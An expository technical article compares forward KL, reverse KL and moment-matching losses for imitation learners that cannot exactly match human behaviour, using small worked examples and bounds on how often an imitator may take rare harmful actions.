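# Forward KL, reverse KL or moment matching when an imitator cannot match the human exactly

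## What an imitator minimizes, and what is left when it cannot match people

Imitation learning trains a machine on records of what people did, so that it acts as they would have. Engineers use it to teach robots to handle objects and cars to steer. The long first stage of training a large language model is also imitation, since the model learns to predict the next word of text that mostly came from people. Part of the method's appeal is safety. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that the main advantage of a perfect copycat is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) considered and rejected six published arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction.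 But Christiano's phrase describes an exact copy, and he doubted that realistic systems can produce one in any rich domain. An inexact copy makes errors, and the training loss (the number that training reduces) strongly influences which errors it makes.

*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The imitator draws its steering angle from a bell curve of fixed width, so training can only move the centre of the curve. Suppose the records split evenly between left and right. Ordinary training then puts the centre at the average recorded angle, which is straight ahead, and the car drives into the obstacle, which the driver never did. More laps of data would not help, because a curve with one peak cannot match steering that has two.

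The *human policy* gives the probability that the human demonstrators choose each action in each situation. The *policy class* is the set of policies that the imitator's architecture, inputs and output format allow it to represent, which here means every bell curve of that one width. A human policy outside the policy class is *unrealizable* (many papers say "misspecified"), and no amount of data gives an exact match. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) separates this misspecification error from two more familiar errors, which come from imperfect search within the policy class and from too few demonstrations. Better algorithms and more data reduce those two errors but not the misspecification error, which depends only on the human policy and the policy class.

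### Why human policies fall outside the class

Often the person knows something that the imitator does not. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues mention hand gestures at intersections, which human drivers read and a car's perception system may not. One can instead predict what a human would probably do given only the car's sensor readings, as Christiano suggests. The imitator can then match how often people take each action but still choose the wrong action in a particular case. If a traffic officer waves six drivers in ten through and stops the other four, an imitator that cannot see the officer may learn to go six times in ten, including some times when the officer is signaling it to stop.

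The imitator's body can also differ from the demonstrator's. A humanoid robot cannot reproduce every human motion, and even a robot that learns from a person steering another robot of the same model may have slightly different limb lengths after wear and tear. Such an imitator may manage only part of a behaviour. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues imagine a humanoid that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get to that point.

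Limited capacity can keep a language model from matching people exactly. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) analyses the last layer of a language model, which turns an internal vector of $h$ numbers into probabilities over a vocabulary of $d$ words. If each context allows $k$ equally likely next words, the number of contexts the layer can store scales as $hd/k$, so a context with ten good continuations takes up about ten times the capacity of a context with one. The vector also needs at least $2k$ numbers for the layer to represent every possible set of $k$ continuations exactly, however good the rest of the network is.

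They tested the idea on a small transformer with 4 million parameters, using artificial text in which each word depended only on the two before it, so the true probabilities were known. Among contexts that were equally frequent in the training data, those with more possible continuations had larger errors, and the model consistently erred by giving probability to words that could not come next. A comparison of a 1-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one on natural text, using the larger model's probabilities in place of the true ones, showed a similar but less clean pattern. In Zucchet and colleagues' analysis, scale helps only asymptotically. A small imitator therefore tends to copy people worst in the situations where their choices vary most.

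The output format alone can prevent a match, as with the bell curve. The "human" in the records is also usually many people. Experts vary in skill and preference, as Ke and colleagues note, and pooling their records produces an average policy that may describe none of them. Pooling adds peaks that a simple policy class cannot fit, though it does not by itself make a policy unrealizable. It also hides who is acting. Someone who begins a task cautiously will probably continue cautiously, but an imitator given only the current moment can start in one person's style and finish in another's.

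The human demonstrator can help narrow the gap. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposed that the demonstrator always perform the task, but in the way that looks most like the machine, while the machine tries to look like the demonstrator and a second AI system guesses which is which. This only works if both can carry out the same method, so it would fail if the human could only walk and the machine could only crawl.

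### Three losses

Write $p(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the human policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $q(a\mid s)$ for the imitator's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far apart two such distributions are. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. It also changes when the two distributions swap places, which gives two different losses. *Forward KL* averages over what people do:

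$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid s)}{q(a\mid s)}.$$

*Reverse KL* averages over what the imitator does:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}.$$

Forward KL penalizes the imitator for giving little probability to something people do, and the loss is infinite if people sometimes take an action that the imitator never takes. Actions that people never take do not appear in the sum, so giving them probability raises the loss only by leaving less for the actions people do take. This is why the bell curve ends up over the obstacle. Its log probability falls with the squared distance from its centre, so the best centre is the point with the smallest average squared distance to all the recorded left and right turns, which lies between them.

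Reverse KL penalizes the imitator for doing what people rarely do, and the penalty is infinite for anything people never do. It has no explicit penalty for leaving out something people do. A narrow bell curve therefore ends up covering either the left turns or the right turns, because people are least likely to go straight ahead. Which side it covers can depend on where training started.

*Moment matching* compares averages and leaves the probabilities of single actions alone. The designer picks a *moment class* $F$, a set of functions that each assign a number to an action in a situation, and the loss is the largest gap between the imitator's average and the human one:

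$$\max_{f\in F}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q}[f(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(s,a)]\Big).$$

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, treat moment matching as a game. One player chooses a policy for the imitator, and the other picks, from a class of functions, the one whose average differs most between the imitator and the human. The class contains the negative of each function, so gaps in both directions count. Their justification is that if the class includes the task's true objective, whatever it is, an imitator that matches every average does as well as the human by that objective.

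The result then depends on which functions the class contains. If it contains only the steering angle, the curve aimed straight at the obstacle has zero loss, because it has the same average angle as the drivers. If we add a function that equals one when the car hits the obstacle and zero otherwise, the same curve has a gap close to one on that function. A curve over the left turns closes that gap, but its average angle no longer matches the drivers', so which curve minimizes the loss depends on how the two functions are scaled relative to each other.

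### What each loss needs

Forward KL is the easiest of the three to minimize, because it doesn't require knowing the human probabilities or letting the imitator act. The human part of the logarithm does not depend on the imitator, so minimizing forward KL amounts to maximizing the average log probability that the imitator assigns to the recorded actions. This is *behaviour cloning*, or supervised learning on human records, such as next-word prediction.

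Computing reverse KL requires knowing how likely a human would have been to do what the imitator just did, and records of human behavior alone do not provide that probability. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, point out that reverse KL is unavailable in ordinary language-model pretraining, where only samples of text exist. It is easy to compute in distillation, where one model is trained to copy another, because the teacher model's probabilities can be read directly. But the student is then imitating a model, and any difference between that model and people remains.

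Ke and colleagues describe two approaches to imitating real people. One is to train a discriminator, a classifier that tells human behaviour from the imitator's, and use it to estimate the probability ratio. The resulting divergence estimate is only a lower bound, and it can need exponentially many samples because the ratio has no upper limit. They also concede that nobody can determine from a finite set of records which actions people never take, and reverse KL is supposed to penalize those actions most heavily. The other approach is to ask a human what they would do in the situations that the imitator reaches. For reverse KL, the divergence between whole runs exactly equals the average divergence per decision in those situations times the *horizon*, the number of successive decisions in the task.

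Methods that use situations the imitator itself reaches are *on-policy*. These situations may be missing from the human records, as when a car has drifted onto the verge. Zucchet and Linderman stress that when the loss compares one decision at a time, the choice of situations is separate from the direction of the KL. Deriving the loss over whole sequences links the two, so reverse KL uses on-policy situations and forward KL uses human ones.

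Swamy and colleagues' scheme has three versions of moment matching. The first matches reward functions, which score each action individually, and requires running the imitator to see where its actions lead. The other two match action values, which score an action by the total reward that follows it. Off-policy action values can be checked on human records alone, but errors may grow faster with the length of the task. On-policy action values require both running the imitator and having a human answer queries.

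| Loss | Human records | Running the imitator | Human probabilities or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (behaviour cloning) | needed | no | no |
| Reverse KL with a discriminator | needed | needed | no |
| Reverse KL with queries | no | needed | needed |
| Moments: rewards | needed | needed | no |
| Moments: off-policy action values | needed | no | no |
| Moments: on-policy action values | no | needed | needed |

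Missing inputs also make moment matching harder. If a function in the moment class depends on context that the imitator cannot see, we cannot evaluate it directly from what the imitator observes. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) tries to solve this problem.

### When the choice makes no difference

If the human policy is realizable, forward and reverse KL have the same optimum, because each is zero exactly when the imitator equals the human policy. The moment-matching loss is also zero there, but with a small moment class it is zero for other policies too, as in the steering angle example.

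The two KLs also nearly agree close to the optimum. Write the imitator's probability as $q=p(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the relative error on each action. Both distributions sum to one, so the average of $\delta$ under the human policy is zero, and expanding the logarithm gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\approx\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\;\approx\;\tfrac12\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\delta(a)^2 .$$

Zucchet and Linderman show that the gradients, the directions in which training pushes the imitator, also agree to first order. So the choice between forward and reverse KL matters only while a substantial gap remains between the imitator and the human, either because no model in the class can match the human or because training has not yet closed the gap.

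The approximation requires $\delta$ to be small on every action, and a small average KL does not guarantee that. Suppose people take some action once in a million times and the imitator takes it once in ten thousand, with everything else in proportion. The imitator takes the action a hundred times too often, but the forward KL is below 0.0001 nats. Ruling this out requires a *likelihood-ratio bound*, a guarantee that the imitator gives no action more than a fixed multiple of its human probability. If the harmful actions are among the rare ones, two imitators with the same average KL can differ greatly in safety.

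### Two kinds of leftover error

When a gap remains, the imitator gives some actions more probability than the human policy does and others less. The extra is *excess probability*. A *dropped behaviour* is something some people do that the imitator does far less often or never. In any one situation, the amounts added and removed are equal because probabilities sum to one, but the loss affects which actions gain probability and which lose it. The bell curve over the left turns puts its excess on left turns, which drivers do make, while the curve in the middle puts its excess on the obstacle.

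Ke and colleagues ask how to design the loss so that an imitator that must fail will "fail elegantly and safely". For the obstacle, they prefer the imitator that copies one side, because its failures look like things the demonstrator has already done. Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives an example in which an imitator does only what a human might do and never completes the task. A person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; otherwise the pile collapses. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can fail just as a person fails. By many natural measures, including KL, the best mimic fails every time. The slow, successful stacking that its designer wants would count entirely as excess probability.

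An imitator that drops some human behaviours can lose people's caution as well as their skill. If one driver in twenty stops when the road ahead is unclear, an imitator that never stops there still resembles the other nineteen. So if some error has to remain, is it safer for the system to occasionally do things people almost never do, or to leave out some of what they do?

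## Exact calculations in small problems

When a problem has only a few actions and a few possible policies, one can compute every loss exactly. This removes sampling error and any doubt about whether training found the best policy in the class.

### Three actions, three policies

Suppose people in some situation take action $a$ 55% of the time, $b$ 44% and $c$ 1%, and $c$ is harmful. The policy class contains only three policies.

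| Policy | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| M | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A and B each take a single common action almost every time, and they take $c$ exactly as often as people do. M takes both common actions but also takes $c$ 40% of the time. The losses rank the three policies differently.

| Loss | A | B | M | Lowest |
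|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (nats) | 1.35 | 1.85 | 0.47 | M |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.53 | 0.74 | 1.18 | A |
| Gap in the frequency of $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | A and B |
| Gap in the frequency of $a$ minus that of $b$ | 0.86 | 1.08 | 0.11 | M |
| Total variation | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.39 | M |

For policy A, the forward KL is

$$0.55\ln\frac{0.55}{0.98}+0.44\ln\frac{0.44}{0.01}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.01}\approx-0.318+1.665+0=1.347.$$

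The large term comes from $b$, which people do 44% of the time and A hardly ever does. For M, the terms for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0.333, 0.169 and −0.037. The term for $c$, the harmful action, is negative because M takes it forty times as often as people do. This excess raises the forward KL only by leaving less probability for $a$ and $b$.

The reverse KL weights the log ratios by the imitator's probabilities. A's terms for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0.566, −0.038 and 0, so nearly dropping $b$ adds nothing to the loss directly, and the loss comes from overusing $a$. M's terms are −0.182, −0.115 and 1.476, and the last is the penalty for $c$.

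Reverse KL protects against harmful actions more than forward KL does, but the difference is one of degree. Let M take $c$ with probability $x$ and split the rest evenly between $a$ and $b$. Forward KL is lower for M than for A until $x$ reaches about 0.76, while reverse KL is lower for M only until $x$ reaches about 0.23. So if M took the harmful action 20% of the time, twenty times the human rate, minimizing reverse KL would still select M, because nearly dropping $b$ gives A a higher reverse KL.

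Moment matching can give either answer, depending on which functions are in the moment class. If the class contains only the frequency of $c$, A and B both have zero loss, even though each has nearly dropped an action that many people take. If it contains only the difference between the frequencies of $a$ and $b$, M has a much lower loss, since its difference of 0 is much closer to the human 0.11 than A's 0.97. With both functions in the class, the largest gap is 0.86 for A and 0.39 for M, so M still has the lower loss. A designer can reverse this by multiplying the function for $c$ by more than about 2.2, but only after working out that $c$ is the action to worry about.

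### Matching every bounded function

One way to try to avoid that problem is to match every moment. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or equivalently the total excess probability, since the amounts added and removed are equal. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, treat it as moment matching over every function with values between −1 and 1. They leave out the half, so their numbers are twice as large. For M, the function with the largest gap is −1 on $c$ and +1 on the other two actions.

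This large moment class includes a function that detects the harmful action $c$, but M still has a lower total variation distance from the human than A does, 0.39 against 0.43. All of M's excess probability is on $c$ and all of A's is on $a$, but total variation measures only the amount of excess. The guarantee is therefore weak. On any objective scored from 0 to 1, M's average is within 0.39 of the human average, and on the objective "avoid $c$" it falls short by the full 0.39.

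Sriperumbudur and colleagues also proved that total variation is the only non-trivial loss that is both a moment-matching loss and an *f-divergence*. The f-divergences are a family of losses of the form

$$D_f(p,q)=\sum_a q(a)\,f\!\left(\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function. With $f(u)=u\log u$ this is forward KL, and with $f(u)=-\log u$ it is reverse KL. Neither KL is therefore a largest gap between averages, whatever functions the class contains. The policy that minimizes a KL can nevertheless match averages, as happens with a bell curve.

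### One bell curve over two peaks

In this version of the earlier example of the driver and the obstacle, the imitator can adjust the width of its bell curve as well as its centre. Half of the human steering angles cluster around −2 and half around 2, in arbitrary units, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each cluster.

The Gaussian with the lowest forward KL has the same mean and variance as the human angles, 0 and $0.5^2+2^2=4.25$. Its standard deviation is about 2.06, so it puts 37% of its probability between −1 and 1, where people steer about 2% of the time. At 0, directly in front of the obstacle, its density is about 720 times the human density. The imitator therefore still often steers toward the obstacle, even though the Gaussian's width can change. Even so, the forward KL is only 0.72 nats, compared with 15.3 for a Gaussian that fits one cluster and ignores the other.

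The order is the opposite for reverse KL, which is 0.69 nats for a curve over one cluster and 2.10 nats for the wide curve. There are two equally good solutions, one over each cluster. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) uses the same kind of example and describes each solution as a local minimum that training can settle into when the peaks are far enough apart.

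The figure of 0.69 is $\ln 2$, and a calculation in *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, explains where it comes from. Suppose the target is a mixture of components that do not overlap, component $j$ has weight $\pi_j$, and the imitator $Q_j$ stays entirely within that component, whose own distribution is $P_j$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_j\,\|\,P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q_j\,\|\,P_j)-\ln\pi_j .$$

If the imitator can copy any one component perfectly, the first term is zero, and copying the component with the largest weight gives the lowest loss. Copying only component $j$ gives a loss of $-\ln\pi_j$, which is small when the other components have little total weight. Leaving out a behaviour that 10% of people show adds 0.105 nats, and leaving out one that 1% show adds 0.01. Reverse KL would therefore barely change even if the missing 1% were the people who stop to check.

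The first term can also make the imitator copy the minority. With components of weight 0.6 and 0.4, the heavier one has an advantage of $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41 nats. The imitator will copy the minority if it fits the majority's behaviour worse than the minority's by more than that amount.

When the peaks overlap, reverse KL leaves out much less of the target. In *f-GAN*, Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) numerically fitted one Gaussian, under several divergences, to a mixture with a third of its weight in a narrow peak at −1 and two thirds in a wide peak at 2. Forward KL again reproduced the mixture's own mean and standard deviation, 1.01 and 1.83. Reverse KL gave a mean of 1.58 and a standard deviation of 1.63, so the curve moved towards the heavier peak without settling on it. Swapping the losses made only a moderate difference. Training on reverse KL raised the forward KL from 0.28 to 0.35,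 and training on forward KL raised the reverse KL from 0.24 to 0.34. The tendencies of forward KL to cover everything and of reverse KL to fit one peak are therefore most pronounced when people's options are well separated, as they are at the obstacle. Zucchet and Linderman also argue that reverse KL's tendency to fit one peak can disappear when the gap between imitator and target becomes too large.

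### Forward KL as moment matching

It is no accident that forward KL reproduced the mean and variance both times. Gaussians belong to the *exponential families*, sets of distributions of the form

$$q_\theta(x)=\exp\big(\theta\cdot g(x)-\psi(\theta)\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is a fixed list of functions, $\theta$ holds one adjustable number for each, and $\psi(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For a Gaussian with free mean and width, the list is $x$ and $x^2$. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, states the general rule: the member of the family with the lowest forward KL is the one whose averages of $g$ agree with the target's.

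*Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting $q_\theta$ into the forward KL yields

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)=-H(p)+\psi(\theta)-\theta\cdot\mathbb{E}_p[g(x)],$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the human policy and does not depend on $\theta$. The derivative of $\psi$ is the imitator's own average of $g$, so setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

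$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[g(x)]=\mathbb{E}_p[g(x)].$$

The expression is convex in $\theta$, so a solution of this equation is a minimum.

Behaviour cloning with such a policy class is thus a form of moment matching, and forward KL, reverse KL and moment matching are not cleanly separate options. In practice, the designer of an explicit moment-matching method writes the functions to be matched into the loss, whereas in behaviour cloning they come with the architecture, often without anyone having thought about which functions it will match. For example, a bell curve of fixed width matches the average steering angle, and one of adjustable width also matches the variance, but neither set of functions takes the obstacle into account.

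Suppose the designer gives the bell curve one more parameter, which raises or lowers its density between −1 and 1 by a constant factor. The family is still exponential, and its list now includes a function equal to one in that interval and zero elsewhere. The forward KL solution must then put exactly as much probability between −1 and 1 as people do, about 2%. Most of the excess probability in front of the obstacle disappears, with the same loss function, because the policy class can now express a gap there.

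The rule needs an exponential family. The class of A, B and M is three isolated points with no parameter to adjust, and M matches neither the human frequency of $c$ nor the human difference between $a$ and $b$.

An imitator can match the frequency of each single decision exactly and still produce runs that no person would. Minka works out an example with two yes-or-no variables that always agree, approximated by two independent ones. The variables can be read as two forks in a road. A quarter of people go left at both and three quarters go right at both, but the imitator's choice at the second fork can't depend on its choice at the first. Minimizing forward KL makes it go right with probability 3/4 each time. This matches the frequencies at each fork exactly, but in 3/8 of its runs the imitator goes left once and right once, which nobody does. Minimizing reverse KL makes it go right at both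 forks every time, so it never reproduces the quarter of people who go left. Minka concludes that none of the approximations is "inherently superior" and that the choice depends on which properties of the original one wants to preserve.

Reverse KL also moves closer to moment matching when a discriminator of limited size estimates it, because the discriminator can detect only some differences. *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning* (2017) shows that, under some conditions, the best solutions in this situation are those that match a set of generalized moments determined by the discriminator. If the discriminator in the three-action example could not distinguish $c$ from $a$, the estimated reverse KL would not penalize confusing the two, however heavily the exact formula does.

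### A bandit and a grid with every policy enumerated

Ke and colleagues based their case for reverse KL partly on exact calculations of this sort. Their framework uses any f-divergence to compare how likely the human and the imitator are to produce each possible sequence of situations and actions. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, so in practice they compare how often each pair of situation and action occurs, averaged over time. They prove that the divergence between pairs is never larger than the divergence between whole sequences, because ignoring the order of events discards information. The loss on pairs can therefore be small even when the whole sequences differ, as at the two forks when the second fork looks the same whichever way the imitator turned at the first.

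Their training method alternates between updating a discriminator on human and imitator runs and adjusting the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward derived from the discriminator's output. Changing $f$ changes the algorithm, and other existing methods besides behaviour cloning fit into the scheme. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains the imitator against a discriminator, minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence if one leaves out its entropy term. That divergence averages the KL from each policy to the midpoint between them. DAgger, in which an expert repeatedly says what to do in situations the imitator has reached, minimizes an upper bound on total variation.

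Ke and colleagues use a racetrack to show how DAgger's loss can be misleading. The imitator leaves the track immediately, then does exactly what the expert would do off the track. Only the first decision is wrong, so the average loss over a long run is small, even though the expert never leaves the track. Reverse KL over the whole run would penalize that first decision very heavily.

One test of whether different divergences lead to different policies used a bandit, a problem with a single situation and one decision. The demonstrator chooses $a$ or $b$ with equal probability. The imitator's policy class contains a policy A that selects $a$, a policy B that selects $b$, and a policy M that takes each of $a$ and $b$ with probability $\varepsilon_0 = 0.28$ and a third action, $c$, the remaining 44% of the time. Reverse KL was lowest for A, while forward KL and Jensen–Shannon were lowest for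 M.

A never takes $b$, so its forward KL is infinite, while M's is $\ln(0.5/0.28)$, or 0.58 nats. M's forward KL stays finite for any $\varepsilon_0$ above zero, so M would beat A and B even if it took $c$ 98% of the time. The Jensen–Shannon result is much less robust. At $\varepsilon_0=0.28$ the divergence is 0.18 for M and 0.22 for A, but the two are equal at $\varepsilon_0=0.25$, and below that Jensen–Shannon ranks A ahead of M, as reverse KL does.

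Ke and colleagues report one exception for reverse KL, which stops favouring A at high values of $\varepsilon_0$. M becomes the right answer at these values, because it takes $c$ less and less often as $\varepsilon_0$ rises towards 0.5, and at 0.5 it is identical to the demonstrator. Their term for $\varepsilon_0$, "control noise", misleadingly makes the exception sound like a failure in noisy conditions.

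Ke and colleagues' second problem is a three-by-three grid with a start, a goal and an undesirable square in the centre. The demonstrator goes around the centre on the left or on the right, and noise affects both the controls and the movement. The imitator's policy assigns one of four directions to each square. Ke and colleagues enumerated all such policies, computed exactly how often each one visits every square and takes every action there, and picked the policy with the smallest value for each divergence. The reverse KL solution goes right at the start and so avoids the centre. The forward KL and Jensen–Shannon solutions go up into it. This is better evidence than the bandit because the policy class is natural and going up is an ordinary choice within it.

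They also tried to reach these solutions by training policies with continuous parameters. On the bandit, forward KL training ended with probabilities of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22 for $a$, $b$ and $c$, and reverse KL training ended with 0.77, 0.06 and 0.17. The reverse KL policy concentrates on one of the demonstrator's actions, as predicted, but it nearly drops $b$ while giving the harmful-looking $c$ a probability only 0.05 lower than forward KL does. If the main concern is how often the imitator does something people don't do, this result is much less impressive than the exact one. This is partly because the parameterization gives every action some probability whatever the parameters are.

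When Ke and colleagues compared sample-based estimates with exact values, the estimates for forward KL and Jensen–Shannon appeared to be too low more often than those for reverse KL. They suggest that this happens for forward KL because the imitator's own samples never include the human actions it leaves out, and those actions make the true divergence infinite. Policies trained with the reverse KL loss typically had lower Jensen–Shannon divergence than policies trained to minimize Jensen–Shannon directly. So some of the advantage they found for reverse KL may come from its being easier to optimize, which is useful to an engineer but does not show which policy is best.

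### Changing the policy class

The results in all these examples depend on the chosen policy class, and a small change to the class can reverse them. In the three-action problem, if the imitator tosses a biased coin before acting and follows A with probability 0.557 and B otherwise, its overall probabilities are 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01, exactly the human policy. Forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and both moment gaps are then all zero, so a little extra randomness in the architecture removes both of the original errors.

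Suppose instead that the coin is unavailable but the class gains a fourth policy, D, with probabilities 0.85, 0.14 and 0.01. Its forward KL is 0.26 nats, its reverse KL is 0.21 nats and its total variation is 0.30. Each is the lowest in the class, so minimizing any of the three losses now selects D, which takes the harmful action no more often than people do. Matching only the difference between $a$ and $b$ still selects M.

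Forward KL can be the safer loss with a different policy class. Suppose 5% of drivers stop when the road ahead is unclear and the others continue, and the imitator can stop either 20% of the time or 0.1% of the time. The forward KL is 0.09 nats for the policy that stops 20% of the time and 0.15 for the one that almost never stops, while the reverse KL is 0.14 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Forward KL therefore selects a car that stops four times as often as people do, which is annoying, and reverse KL selects one with almost none of their caution. Forward KL puts the excess probability on a safe action only because this class has no policy that puts it anywhere else.

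A real network's policy class contains far more policies than these, and nobody can enumerate them to check whether the nearest alternatives to human behaviour resemble M, D or the overcautious driver. Small problems show that each kind of error can occur and how the loss produces it, but not how often a large network will face such a choice. We need a theorem to bound harmful actions for every policy class.

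## Theorems on rare harmful actions and on dropped behaviours

Suppose training ends with a small loss, and we know nothing else about the imitator or its policy class. Let $p$ now be the probability that people cause a particular harmful event, and $q$ the probability that the imitator does. We can find the largest $q$ compatible with each loss by considering only whether the event happens.

### From a loss to a limit on one event

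Sort all outcomes into "event" and "no event", and compare the human and the imitator only on the two totals. Throwing away detail cannot make them look more different, so the KL between the totals is at most the full KL. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, and Ke and colleagues prove the step it needs for any f-divergence. If a group $E$ of outcomes has total probability $p$ under the human policy and $q$ under the imitator, then

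$$\sum_{a\in E} q(a)\,f\!\left(\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\right)\;\ge\;q\,f\!\left(\frac{p}{q}\right).$$

To see why, divide both sides by $q$. The left side becomes a weighted average of $f$ over the ratios $p(a)/q(a)$, and the average of the ratios themselves is $p/q$. The average of a convex function is never below its value at the average. Adding up the two groups gives, for forward KL,

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{imitator}),$$

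and for reverse KL

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\text{imitator}\,\|\,\text{human}).$$

If people almost never cause the event, the first term of the forward formula is close to zero and the second is close to $-\ln(1-q)$. A forward KL of $\varepsilon$ nats therefore limits $q$ to about $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$, however small $p$ is. The reverse formula contains $q\ln(1/p)$, which grows as the event gets rarer, but only logarithmically. The limits on $q$ for an event that people cause one time in a million are as follows.

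| What we know about the imitator | Largest possible $q$ | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL of 0.5 nats | 39% | 390,000 |
| Forward KL of 0.01 nats | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| Reverse KL of 0.5 nats | 5.1% | 51,000 |
| Reverse KL of 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 1,600 |
| Moment gap of 0.01 on the event itself | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| Moment gap of 0.01, event not in the moment class | no limit | no limit |
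| Likelihood ratio of at most 10 | 0.001% | 10 |

Reverse KL limits the event's probability about six to eight times more tightly than forward KL, but it still allows an imitator to cause the event thousands of times more often than people do. If the event is rarer still, and people cause it once in a billion times, the reverse KL limit at 0.5 nats falls only from 5.1% to 3.1%. Any finite reverse KL forces $q$ to zero only when people never cause the event, and in that case a forward KL of 0.5 nats still allows $q$ to be as high as 39%.

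These KL limits are the tightest possible without using facts about the policy class. If we change the human policy by raising the event's probability to $q$ and shrinking everything else in proportion, the full KL equals the KL computed only from the probabilities that the event does or does not happen. Policy M in the three-action problem is close to this worst case. It takes the harmful action 40% of the time, and no policy with the same forward KL could take it more than 40.4% of the time.

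To keep the imitator's rate of the one-in-a-million event within twice the human's, the forward KL would have to be at most about 0.0000003 nats, or the reverse KL at most about 0.0000004. The direction hardly matters at that scale, and no realistic test could confirm a value so small.

Standard inequalities can hide the difference between the two directions. Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between $p$ and $q$ to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 50% at 0.5 nats and 7% at 0.01 nats, whichever KL one puts in. It is useless above 2 nats, where the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still gives a limit. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) states that inequality for a single event $A$ and two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

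$$P(A)+Q(\text{not }A)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}.$$

At 0.5 nats it only limits $q$ to about 70%, again for both directions of KL. A paper that relies on either inequality will make forward and reverse KL look equally protective against rare events.

With moment matching, $q$ is at most $p$ plus the gap if the moment class contains the function that equals one when the event happens and zero otherwise. If the class doesn't contain that function, $q$ may take any value even when the gap is zero. In practice a designer will often have something in between, such as an automatic detector of harmful actions. Suppose the detector catches 90% of them and also wrongly flags one harmless human action in a thousand. An imitator can match the human rate of flags exactly by avoiding the harmless actions that trigger the detector and causing the harmful event 0.11% of the time, about 1,100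 times as often as people do. For a very rare event, the detector's false-alarm rate therefore matters more than the share of harmful actions it catches.

### When harms may be very large

A limit of 0.16% may be acceptable for a dented bumper, but a disaster should be judged by its expected harm, which is its probability multiplied by its size. If people cause a harm of a million units once in a million times, their expected harm is one unit, but an imitator with a reverse KL of 0.01 nats can have an expected harm of about 1,600 units. If they cause a harm of a billion units once in a billion times, their expected harm is still one unit, but the imitator's can be about 800,000. It keeps growing as the event becomes rarer and worse, even though the reverse KL stays the same. Forward KL and a fixed moment gap have the same problem more severely.

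A likelihood-ratio bound does not. If the imitator gives no action more than $k$ times its human probability, then for every harm function $c(a)\ge 0$

$$\sum_a q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;k\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

The sizes of the harms do not matter, and nobody has to know which actions are harmful. Conversely, if the imitator gives even one action more than $k$ times its human probability, and that action is the only harmful one, the expected harm exceeds $k$ times the human level. A guarantee of this form for all possible harms therefore requires a likelihood-ratio bound. Moment matching can also bound a large harm, but only if the designer anticipates that harm and includes it in the moment class at its true size.

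Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed *quantilizers* around this idea. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to perform each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction of the distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth, so it gives each action at most ten times its base probability, and its expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100. Among all strategies with the same limit on expected harm, quantilizing gives the highest expected utility.

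A low KL is the wrong thing to look for in an imitator if very large harms are the main worry. A quantilizer does terribly by KL. A 0.1-quantilizer has a reverse KL of $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, because every action it might choose has ten times its base probability, and its forward KL is infinite because it drops nine tenths of what people do. Yet it causes the one-in-a-million event at most ten times as often as people do, while an imitator with a reverse KL of 0.01 nats may cause it 1,600 times as often.

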